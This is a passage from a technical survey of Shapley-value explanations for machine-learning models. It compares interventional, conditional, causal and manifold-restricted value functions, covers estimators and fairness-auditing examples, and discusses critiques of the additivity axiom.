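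A simpler simulation explains the error in random forests. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$, so the data lie close to the diagonal of a square. Shuffling $x_2$ produces points in the empty corners, for example with a large $x_1$ and a small $x_2$. A tree predicts by averaging the training records in the same leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty corner must also cover an area that contains records. For the example point, those records have large values of both features in some trees and small values of both in others. In the second case the prediction is far too low. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore makes the forest less accurate, and $x_2$ looks important although it has no influence on the outcome. Neural networks had a different problem. When several were trained on the same kind of data, their predictions differed much more in the empty corners than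 near the diagonal.

More data helped when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong, the two correlated features still ranked too high even with 5,000 records. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the test case and again found that unrestricted shuffling gave the wrong importance for the correlated pair. Restricting the shuffles produced lower values.

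Hooker and Mentch also tried four measures that avoid extrapolating to impossible inputs. One draws the feature's new values from their distribution given the other features, and the other three retrain the model after dropping or replacing the feature. All four gave the same ranking. They placed the two correlated features below the others with the same coefficient, because each of the pair can partly replace the other. The measures therefore reflect how much information a feature adds to the rest, not the size of its coefficient.

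The choice also mattered on real data about hourly bicycle rentals, where temperature seemed important under the standard permutation measure but quite unimportant when Hooker and Mentch retrained the model after shuffling. These results are indirect evidence about Shapley values, because permutation importance changes one feature at a time and measures error. But the interventional rule uses the same kind of mixed inputs, often with many features replaced at once.

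### Tests with a known answer

Frye and colleagues tested Shapley values directly, calling interventional values "off-manifold" and conditional values "on-manifold". In their clearest experiment, a model had to detect outliers among 10,000 artificial records with 20 features. Each record had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and its features were noisy readings of that value, except that the first five features of an outlier were readings of the opposite value. The model, a set of trees designed to find anomalies, identified all the outliers, which made up 1% of the records.

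A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest shares to the first five features. With very little noise, the interventional rule failed to do this for a quarter of outliers, and with the most noise it failed for two-thirds. The conditional rule failed far less often. Independent replacement created outliers of its own. If a coalition contains only normal features with values near 0, and the rest come from a record with values near 1, the mixture looks anomalous before any of the first five features is added to the coalition.

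These mixtures really are unlike normal records, so the model may have been right about them, but they are a poor reference for explaining what makes this record unusual. The test also favoured the conditional rule in one respect, because Frye and colleagues had generated the data and could draw from the exact conditional distributions.

Frye and colleagues also tested ways of measuring a feature's importance over a whole dataset. For each record, they divided the model's predicted probability of the correct class among the features, then averaged each feature's shares across the records. The total of these averages measures how much better the model does than guesswork, so a negative share suggests that a feature makes the model worse. They built a small example that can be read as disease severity, treatment intensity and death. Severely ill patients receive more treatment and die more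 often, but among equally ill patients, treatment slightly lowers the death rate. Treatment's interventional share was negative and its conditional share was positive. Similarly, when a neural network estimated the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, from closely correlated weights and lengths, one measurement had a large negative interventional share, while all the conditional shares were positive.

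Frye and colleagues also found that conditional shares agreed with shares calculated by retraining. They used survey data on ten drugs to predict whether people had taken an eleventh, LSD. They calculated the conditional shares from one random forest. For the retraining shares, they trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and used its accuracy as the worth of that subset. Path-dependent TreeSHAP was closer to the interventional shares.

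The agreement has a simple mathematical reason. As a model becomes more accurate, its output $f_y(x)$ approaches the true probability $p(y\mid x)$ of the outcome $y$, and the conditional worth of a coalition approaches

$$v(S) = p(y\mid x_S)$$

This is the probability of the outcome given the present features, and it no longer depends on the model. That may be ideal for a doctor who wants to learn which symptoms predict a disease. It is less helpful to an engineer who wants to compare two accurate models, because their explanations will be nearly identical even if the models work very differently.

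Frye and colleagues also explained a network that classified handwritten digits. The pen strokes were clearly visible in the conditional explanations, while the interventional explanations were fainter and more scattered. They judged this by looking at randomly chosen digits, so it is weaker evidence than the outlier test.

Their most worrying result came from two neural networks that used census data to predict whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The networks were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. Yet the interventional share of sex was zero in one of them, while the conditional rule explained both similarly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues more generally that explanations that depend on off-manifold outputs can badly misrepresent how a model behaves on real data. The share of zero may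 be accurate about the input field for sex, but an auditor would be wrong to take it as evidence that the network treated men and women alike.

### Estimating the conditional averages

The drug survey had only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could find people who matched on any subset of them. Matching rarely works with continuous measurements, so the analyst has to estimate the conditional averages another way.

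Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept KernelSHAP's regression but changed how it fills in absent features. Their simplest method assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The absent features are then also normal given the present ones, with mean

$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-\mu_S)$$

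For example, if income is above average and correlates positively with savings, the method draws savings from a distribution with a higher mean. A second method, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes normality only in how the features depend on each other. A third method draws absent values from real records and gives more weight to records whose present features are close to the input's. A bandwidth controls how fast the weight falls with distance. If the bandwidth is very large, all records count equally and the method becomes ordinary KernelSHAP.

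Weighting records by similarity worked well when the coalition had up to three features. With more features, few records were close on all of them, and assuming a normal distribution gave better results. Aas and colleagues therefore combined the two methods, using similar records for small coalitions and the normal distribution for larger ones.

They tested the methods on simulated data where they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP was accurate when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. A harder test used an ensemble of boosted trees and ten features with skewed distributions and many extreme values. The table gives the average absolute error per share.

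| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar records | 0.307 |
| Similar records and normal distribution combined | 0.199 |

The combined method removed about five-sixths of KernelSHAP's error. But Aas and colleagues measured error against the conditional values, so their test shows how well each method estimates those values, not whether they are the right target. KernelSHAP would have had the lower error if the target had been the interventional values. Janzing and colleagues' experiments on linear models have the same limitation, since they take the interventional values as the target.

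The size of the gap still matters in practice. For example, Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, and sorted the features into 12 groups of related ones. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to the combined method was the one that lowered it most according to KernelSHAP.

Frye and colleagues proposed two methods meant to work for images and other complex data as well. The first is a generative model of the absent features. An encoder network compresses each full record into a few hidden numbers, and a decoder network reconstructs the record from them. A second encoder receives only the present features and learns to predict the same hidden numbers. To estimate $v(S)$, one draws hidden numbers from this second encoder, decodes them into complete records, and averages the explained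 model's outputs for those records. The same generative model can be used to explain any number of models trained on the same data.

Their second method learns the value function directly. It trains a surrogate network $g$ that receives a record with the absent features masked and tries to match the original model's output on the full record:

$$\min_g\; E\left[\left(f(x)-g(x_S)\right)^2\right]$$

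When some features are hidden, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average output given the visible features. This average is the conditional $v(S)$, so a well-trained $g$ gives the value of any coalition in a single run. The surrogate needs retraining for every new model, but it was more accurate than the generator on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. On the abalone data, the mean squared error was 0.0647 with independent replacement, 0.0293 with the generator and 0.0200 with the surrogate. On the drug data, the surrogate's error was 0.0441, close to the lowest possible value of 0.0436, which isn't zero because the visible features don't fully determine the output.

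### Which estimator to use

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) tested six classes of estimator. Methods that assume a particular distribution were usually the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, the best options were generative models and regressions similar in form to the model being explained. Regressions were often slow to train but quick to use, whereas methods that sample the absent features were often quick to train but slow to use. An analyst with thousands of predictions to explain may therefore prefer a regression.

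*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) proposes a neural model as an alternative to kernel density estimation, a standard way to estimate a distribution without assuming its shape. Kernel density estimation becomes very demanding with many features and needs a separate conditional density for each combination of them. *shapr* (2025) describes software for R and Python that offers many of the existing estimators and lets users add their own regression methods.

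*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on over 100 million synthetic tables, to try to avoid the slow training. TabPFN takes a dataset as part of its input and predicts new rows without further training, so one can apply it to each coalition in turn. In a simulation with eight normally distributed features, methods that assumed a normal or similar distribution were the most accurate, but they became notably worse when the data followed a different distribution. TabPFN did better than simpler regressions, which missed the interactions between features, and it beat the generative methods when the correlation between neighbouring features was 0.5 or more. Across all the tests, including those on real data, it was usually the best method or only slightly behind, and it was much faster than its closest rivals. It was strongest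 on smooth models, while tree-based regressions did slightly better on models with sudden jumps. The tests used few features so that they could include every coalition.

Aanes (2025), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, speeds up a simpler approach that fits a linear regression for each coalition. Solving the regressions jointly instead of one at a time cut the time from hours to minutes or seconds without losing accuracy, and one case study fitted over two million regressions within minutes. Linear regression is still a poor estimator if the model's conditional averages aren't close to linear.

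### What conditioning costs

All these estimators approximate the same quantity, and even a perfect estimate of it would credit a feature the model never uses, like the second of Janzing and colleagues' identical columns. Taufiq and colleagues also raise this objection.

Kumar and colleagues stress that exact conditional values for $d$ features can require modelling $2^d$ different distributions. A single surrogate model avoids estimating them one by one, but it has to be accurate for every pattern of missing features. Taufiq and colleagues say that training it is even harder than training the original model.

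Errors in the estimator cause errors in the explanation. Suppose a model has two features and the estimated worth of the second one alone is too high by 0.1. The second feature's share is then too high by 0.05, and the first feature's is too low by 0.05. The total is still correct, so checking that the shares add up won't reveal the mistake. Two analysts using different estimators can also get different shares for the same model and input, as the range of errors in Aas and colleagues' test suggests.

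The interventional rule needs only a set of records and the model, so it avoids this source of error. Supporters of the conditional rule can reply that their errors can at least be measured. Frye and colleagues could compare estimators by how well they predicted the model's outputs on held-out records. The interventional rule can run the model on impossible records, such as those of pregnant men, and nobody can collect real data to check whether those predictions are sensible.

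### When a proxy should get credit

Some auditors want an explanation to credit features the model doesn't use. The classic case is redlining, the practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. A lender could exclude a racial group without recording race, because postcodes carry much of the same information. Kumar and colleagues cite 2018 work by Philip Adler and others, which holds that a feature's influence depends partly on how well the other features predict it. The conditional rule fits that principle because it can credit a feature that helps predict the inputs the model does use.

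Suppose two groups of equal size live in two districts. In the north, 90% of residents belong to group A, and in the south, 90% belong to group B. A lender approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south, and its model doesn't use group membership. For an applicant from group B who lives in the south, the model's output is 0 and the average output is 0.5, so the attributions must sum to −0.5. The interventional rule assigns all of this to the district. The conditional rule assigns −0.3 to the district and −0.2 to group membership, because knowing only that someone belongs to group B lowers their expected approval rate from 50% to 10%.

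An auditor looking for discrimination might well prefer the second answer. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that removing a protected attribute, such as race or sex, doesn't ensure equal treatment, because other features can encode it. The auditor would therefore learn very little from a share of zero for an attribute the model doesn't use. But the auditor can't tell from the conditional share of −0.2 whether the lender uses group membership itself or something correlated with it, and may need to know which.

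As in Sundararajan and Najmi's example, the result also depends on which other features the auditor includes. Kumar and colleagues show this with an exact copy of a feature. Suppose a model outputs 1 only if two independent yes-or-no features, A and B, are both "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. When both are "yes", each gets a conditional share of 3/8. If the auditor adds C, a copy of B, then A's share rises to 5/12, while B and C get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together, which is less than B got alone. If B is a protected attribute and C is a perfect proxy for it, two audits of the same model could report shares of 3/8 and 1/6 for B, depending on whether they include C.

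Conditional shares can also miss a dependence entirely. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives an example where the protected attribute is the square of a feature $x_1$, and the model is a linear function of $x_1$ alone. Suppose $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the model outputs $x_1$. The protected attribute is then 1 or 4, and the average output is 0 in both groups, so the attribute's conditional share is zero for everyone. But if the lender approves only applicants with an output above 1.5, half of the people in group 4 get loans and nobody in group 1 does.

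Ferrara describes a solution that trains a second classifier to predict the protected attribute from the shares of all the features together. If the classifier does better than chance, the explanations differ between groups, even if approval rates are equal. In the example with two districts, this also works with interventional shares. The district's share is 0.5 for everyone in the north and −0.5 for everyone in the south, so a classifier could guess an applicant's group correctly 90% of the time. An auditor can therefore detect a proxy without giving credit to a feature the model doesn't use. The test would also flag a legitimate criterion that one group meets more often, so the auditor would still have to decide whether the lender was justified in using it.

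## Whether causal knowledge or a compromise can settle what absence means

The interventional rule can evaluate a model on impossible inputs, such as pregnant men, and the conditional rule can credit a feature that the model never uses. Some researchers think that both rules are sound and that the choice between them should depend on the purpose of the explanation. Others have designed new rules by adding causal knowledge or combining elements of the existing two.

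### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that neither rule is right in general. They recommended the interventional rule for finding out what a particular model does, and the conditional rule for using a model to learn about the world.

Their example of a program is a bank's model of loan defaults. They trained a logistic regression on Lending Club data and ranked each applicant's features by their shares. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

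For a linear model, this result follows from arithmetic. A feature's interventional share is exactly how much the log-odds change when someone sets the feature to its average, so no other ranking could have lowered the log-odds faster. The experiment confirms only that interventional shares describe the effect of editing one field of the application form.

The example of learning about the world is a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from patients and simulated the response as the sum of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average absolute shares. The conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes up to each position in the list than the interventional ranking did.

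The Lasso tends to keep only a few genes from a correlated group, and it can drop the ones that matter. The interventional rule gives a dropped gene zero, while the conditional rule gives it some of the credit of the genes that remain. Chen and colleagues also tried an elastic net, a regression whose penalty spreads the coefficients over correlated genes. Its interventional shares identified the true genes about as well as the Lasso's conditional shares did. The elastic net took seconds to fit, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional shares took six hours. A scientist may therefore be able to solve the problem by changing the model instead of the value function.

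Rozenfeld rejects the idea that an explanation's purpose should decide what absence means, because his objection that conditioning treats correlation as causation would apply to any explanation. He thinks analysts who supply no causal knowledge still make causal assumptions. He would prefer them to state these assumptions, and he exempts methods that do so from his objection.

### Adding causes before their effects

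Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional rule but change how much each order counts. They object to symmetry because it forces two features with the same information to share credit equally, even if one is known to cause the other. Their method replaces the equal weights with weights $w(\pi)$ that add up to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v) = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

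Any such weights preserve efficiency, dummy and additivity. Sundararajan and Najmi used this freedom to find a gap in Lundberg and Lee's theorem, and Frye and colleagues use it to include causal knowledge. Without a complete causal graph, an analyst who knows that age influences education, but not the reverse, can exclude every order that puts education before age and weight the remaining orders equally.

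The lender from the previous section approves everyone in the northern district and nobody in the southern one. For the southern applicant from group B, the shares must add up to −0.5. Suppose group membership influences where people live.

| Orders that count | Share of group membership | Share of district |
|---|---|---|
| Both orders equally | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Group first | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| District first | 0 | −0.5 |

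Adding the group first measures everything one can predict from membership, including through its connection with the district, while adding the district first measures only what membership contributes once the district is known. Frye and colleagues recommend adding the district first when testing for discrimination if the district counts as a legitimate reason for a decision.

They tried that test on artificial data about university admissions. In one dataset, gender affected admission only because women applied more often to the more competitive department. In another, men also received more of the unrecorded referrals that helped applicants. The admission rates were similar, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the first dataset and 64% and 36% in the second. When the department was added before gender, gender's average share was practically zero in the first dataset but not in the second.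 Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases. The test relies on the assumption that the choice of department is a fair reason for unequal admission rates, which someone has to decide on other grounds.

In a model that predicts income from real census data, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary conditional rule but the largest share under the new one, because it helps predict later features such as marital status, occupation and working hours. It accounted for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy.

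A stronger test used one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 measurements, which a network classified by whether the patient was having a seizure. Measurements could be added only in time order, so each one's share was the accuracy gained by adding it to the earlier ones. The shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 measurements, while ordinary Shapley values gave substantial credit to the whole recording. Frye and colleagues then checked the shares without using Shapley values, by training separate networks on the recording up to each point. Those networks' accuracies closely followed the running total of the shares.

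In exchange, the user has to get the causal order right. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong order would cancel the benefits, and they recommend asking a domain expert to verify the order. An order can also change the shares even when neither feature affects the other. Suppose two independent yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time, and a model outputs 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". For an output of 1, each feature's ordinary share is 1/4. If an analyst keeps the same model and data but declares that the first feature precedes the second, their shares become 0 and 1/2.

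### Intervening on the world

That example comes from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, who put causal knowledge into the value function instead:

$$v(S) = E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$$

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression to mean setting some of the model's inputs, which leaves the other inputs unchanged. Heskes and colleagues use it to mean changing the real features, so setting the season to winter also lowers the temperature. Their causal Shapley values weight all feature orders equally and so keep symmetry, although one can also combine the new value function with asymmetric weights.

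Rozenfeld's linear model, $f=4x_2$, shows what this changes. The model ignores $x_1$, but the two features have a correlation of 0.5. Both equal 1 in the input, so there are 4 points to divide between them. The table gives $x_1$'s share for four ways the correlation could have arisen, and the rest goes to $x_2$.

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
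|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A hidden common cause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Each influences the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The interventional and conditional columns are constant because those rules use no causal information. Asymmetric conditional values differ between the two directions of causation, but they are the same for a hidden common cause as for mutual influence, since neither case gives the features an order. Causal values give $x_1$ credit only if changing it would change $x_2$.

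Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the average output when $x_1$ takes its actual value and the distribution of the absent features stays the same. The indirect part comes from the effect of $x_1$ on those features. All of $x_1$'s credit in the table is indirect. Interventional values contain only direct effects, so they assign no credit to a root cause that acts entirely through other features.

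Heskes and colleagues compared the rules on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., specifying that the season affects the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012, the temperature was about 13°C, and the model predicted a little over 6,100 rentals for the first day and a little over 6,200 for the second. The interventional rule explained both predictions almost identically, mainly by the temperature, although 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric values emphasised the season, and causal values gave credit to both season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural and cite psychological theories in its support, but they tested no users and say that user studies are still needed.

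To compute causal values, the user has to provide a partial causal order of the features. For features that share a place in the order, the user must also say whether they influence each other or have a hidden common cause. *shapr* can use this information to compute both asymmetric and causal values. It still has to estimate conditional distributions, which raises the difficulties described in the previous section, and some causal effects can't be calculated from observational data even when the graph is known.

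Even with a correct causal graph, we must choose which feature orders to count. When $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the share of $x_1$ is 1 if we count both orders (the symmetric version) and 2 if we count only the causal order (the asymmetric version). Heskes and colleagues think the choice should depend on the context. They lean towards the asymmetric version when events have a clear order in time, and towards the symmetric one when the causal knowledge may be wrong.

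### Weighting outputs by density

Other researchers have tried to make the shares less dependent on unrealistic inputs without asking for causal knowledge. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, start from Baseline Shapley, which fills absent features with the values of a reference input $b$. They multiply the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the resulting mixture:

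$$v(S) = f(x_S,b_{\bar S})\,p(x_S,b_{\bar S})$$

Yeh and colleagues call the result Joint Baseline Shapley. If the model's output changes by 100 at an input with a density of 0.0001, the worth of the coalition changes by only 0.01. They make this kind of robustness an axiom, along with conditions such as linearity in both the model and the density, and prove that theirs is the only value function that satisfies them all. The conditional rule isn't robust in this sense, because when the present features have a rare combination of values, it averages only over rare inputs.

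To test robustness, Yeh and colleagues trained a network on census data with a deliberate bias by sex. They then retrained it to reverse the bias on unrealistic inputs only, so that it still made the same prediction for over 99% of test records. The share attributed to sex became negative under the baseline and interventional rules. It fell by more than half under two estimators of the conditional rule, although Yeh and colleagues had manipulated the surrogate network that one of these estimators uses to estimate the conditional averages. It fell only slightly under Joint Baseline.

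The method did less well at explaining the model's output. In a test on 50 photographs, Yeh and colleagues removed the pixels with the largest shares first and plotted how the model's score fell. They then measured the area under that curve, where a smaller area is better.

| Score measured | Joint Baseline | Baseline | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
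| Output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

Joint Baseline Shapley was the best at finding pixels that affect the product, which is the quantity it divides among them. Ordinary Baseline Shapley was better at finding pixels that affect the output alone.

Taufiq and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, because the shares explain $f\cdot p$ instead of $f$. In their example, two independent features each follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so multiplying it by the output cancels $x_1$. Joint Baseline Shapley therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model doesn't use, and none to $x_1$. The shares also no longer add up to a difference between two predictions, which was a large part of their appeal to auditors.

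### Discarding unrealistic mixtures

Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap. It starts with the interventional rule but averages only over inputs in a region $Z$ that contains realistic data:

$$v(S) = E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in Z]$$

In the simplest case, an analyst keeps the present features, fills in the absent ones from random records, discards the mixtures outside $Z$, and averages the model's outputs for the rest. A classifier trained to recognise realistic records can define $Z$. If two models' outputs differ by at most some amount inside $Z$, the worth of every coalition also differs by at most that amount, whatever the models do outside $Z$.

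In one test, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function equal to $x_1$. They then added $5x_2$ to the function outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. The percentages are the proportion of the 500 inputs for which $x_2$ received a larger share than $x_1$ in absolute value.

| Rule | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | Over 50% |
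| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

On the original function, the conditional rule ranked $x_2$ first for over 30% of inputs, and a version of Joint Baseline Shapley that averages over many baselines ranked it first for about 20%. ManifoldShap made a few mistakes that the interventional rule avoids, but it was much less sensitive to the alteration.

For two crime datasets, Taufiq and colleagues also built classifiers that used only race on realistic records and only two artificial columns on all others. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most records and never ranked an artificial column first. The other rules ranked an artificial column first more often than race. The test favoured ManifoldShap, because the classifiers switched from race to the artificial columns at the same boundary ManifoldShap used to define realistic records. An auditor wouldn't know where a dishonest developer had drawn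 that boundary. Taufiq and colleagues had also made the artificial columns correlate with race specifically to expose the weakness of the conditional rule.

Enlarging the region $Z$ brings the shares closer to the interventional ones but gives less protection against strange outputs. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that the method becomes less accurate about causes when realistic data occupy only a thin part of the input space.

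Janzing and colleagues' example of two identical columns is an extreme case. The only realistic inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), so after we set the unused column to 1, we must discard every mixture in which the other column is 0. ManifoldShap then gives the unused column 1/4, the same as the conditional rule. ManifoldShap guarantees zero for an unused feature only if changing that feature can never move an input out of $Z$. Strong dependence between features makes that condition fail, and it also creates the dispute between the two original rules.

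### Copies, groups and the choice of players

All these rules take the list of players as given, but when features are dependent, the choice of players affects the shares. The previous section's copied-feature example used the model $f=A\cdot B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both 1 in the input. Adding $C$, an exact copy of $B$, changed all the conditional shares.

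This happens because $B$ and $C$ carry the same information, so whichever arrives later adds nothing. $A$ adds 1/4 if it arrives before both of them and 1/2 otherwise. It arrives before both in a third of the orders, compared with half when there was no $C$, so its share rises.

| Players | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | – |
| $A$, $B$ and $C$ | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
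| $A$ and the pair $\{B,C\}$ | 0.375 | 0.375 for the pair | |

Adding the shares of $B$ and $C$ after the calculation gives only 0.333, so the analyst has to group them beforehand. As the number of copies of $B$ grows, the share of $A$ approaches 0.5 and the combined share of the copies approaches 0.25. A bank that records the same information in many columns would therefore make that information look less important.

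The interventional rule gives $C$ no share if the model doesn't use it. But a model could compute $A\cdot B\cdot C$, which gives the same output as $A\cdot B$ for every possible input. With absent features taken from whole records, the interventional shares of $A$, $B$ and $C$ are then 0.333, 0.208 and 0.208. If $B$ and $C$ are treated as one player, $A$ and the pair again get 0.375 each. Grouping makes the interventional and conditional rules agree here because the two remaining players are independent. For similar reasons, Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting models in terms of independent underlying factors.

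If someone needs separate shares for $B$ and $C$, one option is to count only the orders in which they arrive next to each other. $A$ keeps its 0.375, and $B$ and $C$ each get half of the pair's share. Game theorists call this the Owen value.

Real features rarely divide into independent groups, and large groups hide information. In the example of the two districts, merging group membership and district into one player gives that player the whole −0.5 under both rules. The rules agree because, after the merge, no one can ask whether the lender used group membership itself. Whoever defines the groups can therefore decide what an audit can find. Aas and colleagues grouped related bank-transaction features, which is sensible for a readable explanation, but a lender could also put a sensitive feature into a broad group.

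A model can instead learn the groups during training. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose output is, by construction, a weighted sum of contributions from groups of features. It proves that one number per feature can't capture certain functions that multiply features together. For example, if the model computes $A\cdot B$, both features equal 1 and the baseline is zero, adding either feature alone changes nothing, while adding both changes the output by 1. No pair of separate contributions fits all three results, but a single contribution for the group $\{A,B\}$ does.

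Their method learns which features to put into each group, runs an existing model on each group separately, and learns how to weight the results. The groups can differ from one input to the next, and nobody has to label them. But training selects groups that help the new network predict well, and these may not match the categories an auditor cares about. The explanation also applies to the new network, whose predictions can differ from those of the original model. And the theorem concerns features that act together in a function, whereas $B$ and $C$ are a problem because they carry the same information in the data, so groups that work well for one problem may work poorly for the other.

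### What evidence could decide

Measuring a model and its data can't establish one value function for every use. In the example with two identical columns, the unused column gets either 0 or 1/4, depending on the rule. We already know the model and the data distribution exactly in that example, so more data or a better estimator wouldn't remove the disagreement.

An experiment can compare rules only after someone chooses a target, and that choice often determines which rule scores best. Taufiq and colleagues measured error against the interventional values of the unaltered function, so their tests share this limitation with those of Janzing and colleagues and of Aas and colleagues.

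Evidence is more useful once the user specifies what the Shapley values should predict. Interventional values are the natural choice for predicting how changing one input field affects the model's output. Conditional values have the better record, including in the test on brain recordings, of predicting the accuracy of a new model trained without certain columns. Causal values are needed to predict how the output would respond to a real change in a feature, and a real-world experiment could show whether the assumed causal graph is right.

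One rule could still suffice if everyone who asks for an explanation wants the same prediction. Rozenfeld comes close to assuming this when he says explanation is always about how the model produced its output. The elastic-net result gives him some support because it suggests that scientists could keep the interventional rule and answer their questions about the data by choosing a better model. But an auditor who asks whether a lender's decisions differ by race is also asking about the data, and usually can't choose the lender's model.

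## The view that a cooperative game is the wrong model of explanation

Both sides of the dispute over absent features assume that an explanation should divide a total among players. Some critics reject that assumption. Many of their examples have a single feature or independent features. In these cases the interventional and conditional rules give the same shares, so the choice between them can't be the problem.

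### Adding two games

The additivity axiom says that a player's share in the sum of two games equals the sum of their shares in each game. This is natural for payoffs. If the same partners run a bakery and a café, each partner's income is the sum of what the two businesses pay them. Kumar and colleagues argue that the sum of two games has no such clear meaning when the game is an explanation. They cite a game theory textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the symmetry and dummy axioms.

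Without additivity, other rules become possible, including one that gives zero to every feature that never changes the value function and splits the total equally among the others. Suppose a model computes $10x_1+0.1x_2$, the features are independent, and each is 1 above its average. The Shapley values are 10 and 0.1, while the equal-split rule gives 5.05 to each. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity is needed to get a sensible answer here, but they object that it guarantees sensible answers only for models that are sums.

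Additivity does have a concrete meaning for ensembles of trees, where it lets TreeSHAP add up the shares from the separate trees. Rejecting it also doesn't rule out the Shapley value, because Young's theorem derives the same rule from efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity. A critic who wants a different rule therefore has to reject one of those three axioms, which are easier to defend than additivity. The equal-split rule, for example, fails monotonicity, because the share of $x_1$ changes when the model starts to rely more on $x_2$.

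### Equal shares in a product

Kumar and colleagues' main example of a model that isn't a sum is the product of $d$ independent features, each with an average of zero:

$$f(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_d$$

Replacing any feature with random values brings the average output to zero, so every coalition except the full one has value zero. The last feature added is therefore credited with the whole output, and each feature is last equally often. Every feature's share is $f(x)/d$, whatever the feature's value.

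For example, if a model multiplies two features, the input (100, 0.1) gives an output of 10, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 5. But raising the first feature by 1 adds only 0.1 to the output, while raising the second by 1 adds 100. The equal values don't show which change would move the prediction most. Kumar and colleagues conclude that, for this purpose, Shapley values are as uninformative for products as the equal-split rule is for linear models.

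The equal shares are a reasonable answer to a different question, namely how necessary each feature is to the output, because setting either feature to its average reduces the output from 10 to zero. The result also depends on the averages being exactly zero. If both features average 1 and the input is (5, 2), the total to divide is 9, and the shares are 6 and 3. The example is still relevant in practice, since analysts often rescale features to average zero before fitting a model.

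### A positive share at the peak

A second example has only one feature, $x$, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model is $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, and its average output is 0. Kumar and colleagues consider a person with $x=1$, who scores 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is +2. Any change in $x$ would lower the score, because 2 is the model's maximum, but the person might conclude from the positive Shapley value that a higher $x$ would raise it.

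| $x$ | Score | Share of $x$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | Score rises |
| 1 | 2 | +2 | Score falls |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | Score falls |

The people at 0 and 2 have the same share but need opposite advice. Weighting the orders differently would not help, because with a single feature there is only one order, and efficiency alone determines the share. The share measures how far the prediction is from the average and contains no information about the slope. The next section explains an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and others, which is a more general result about what users can infer from such numbers.

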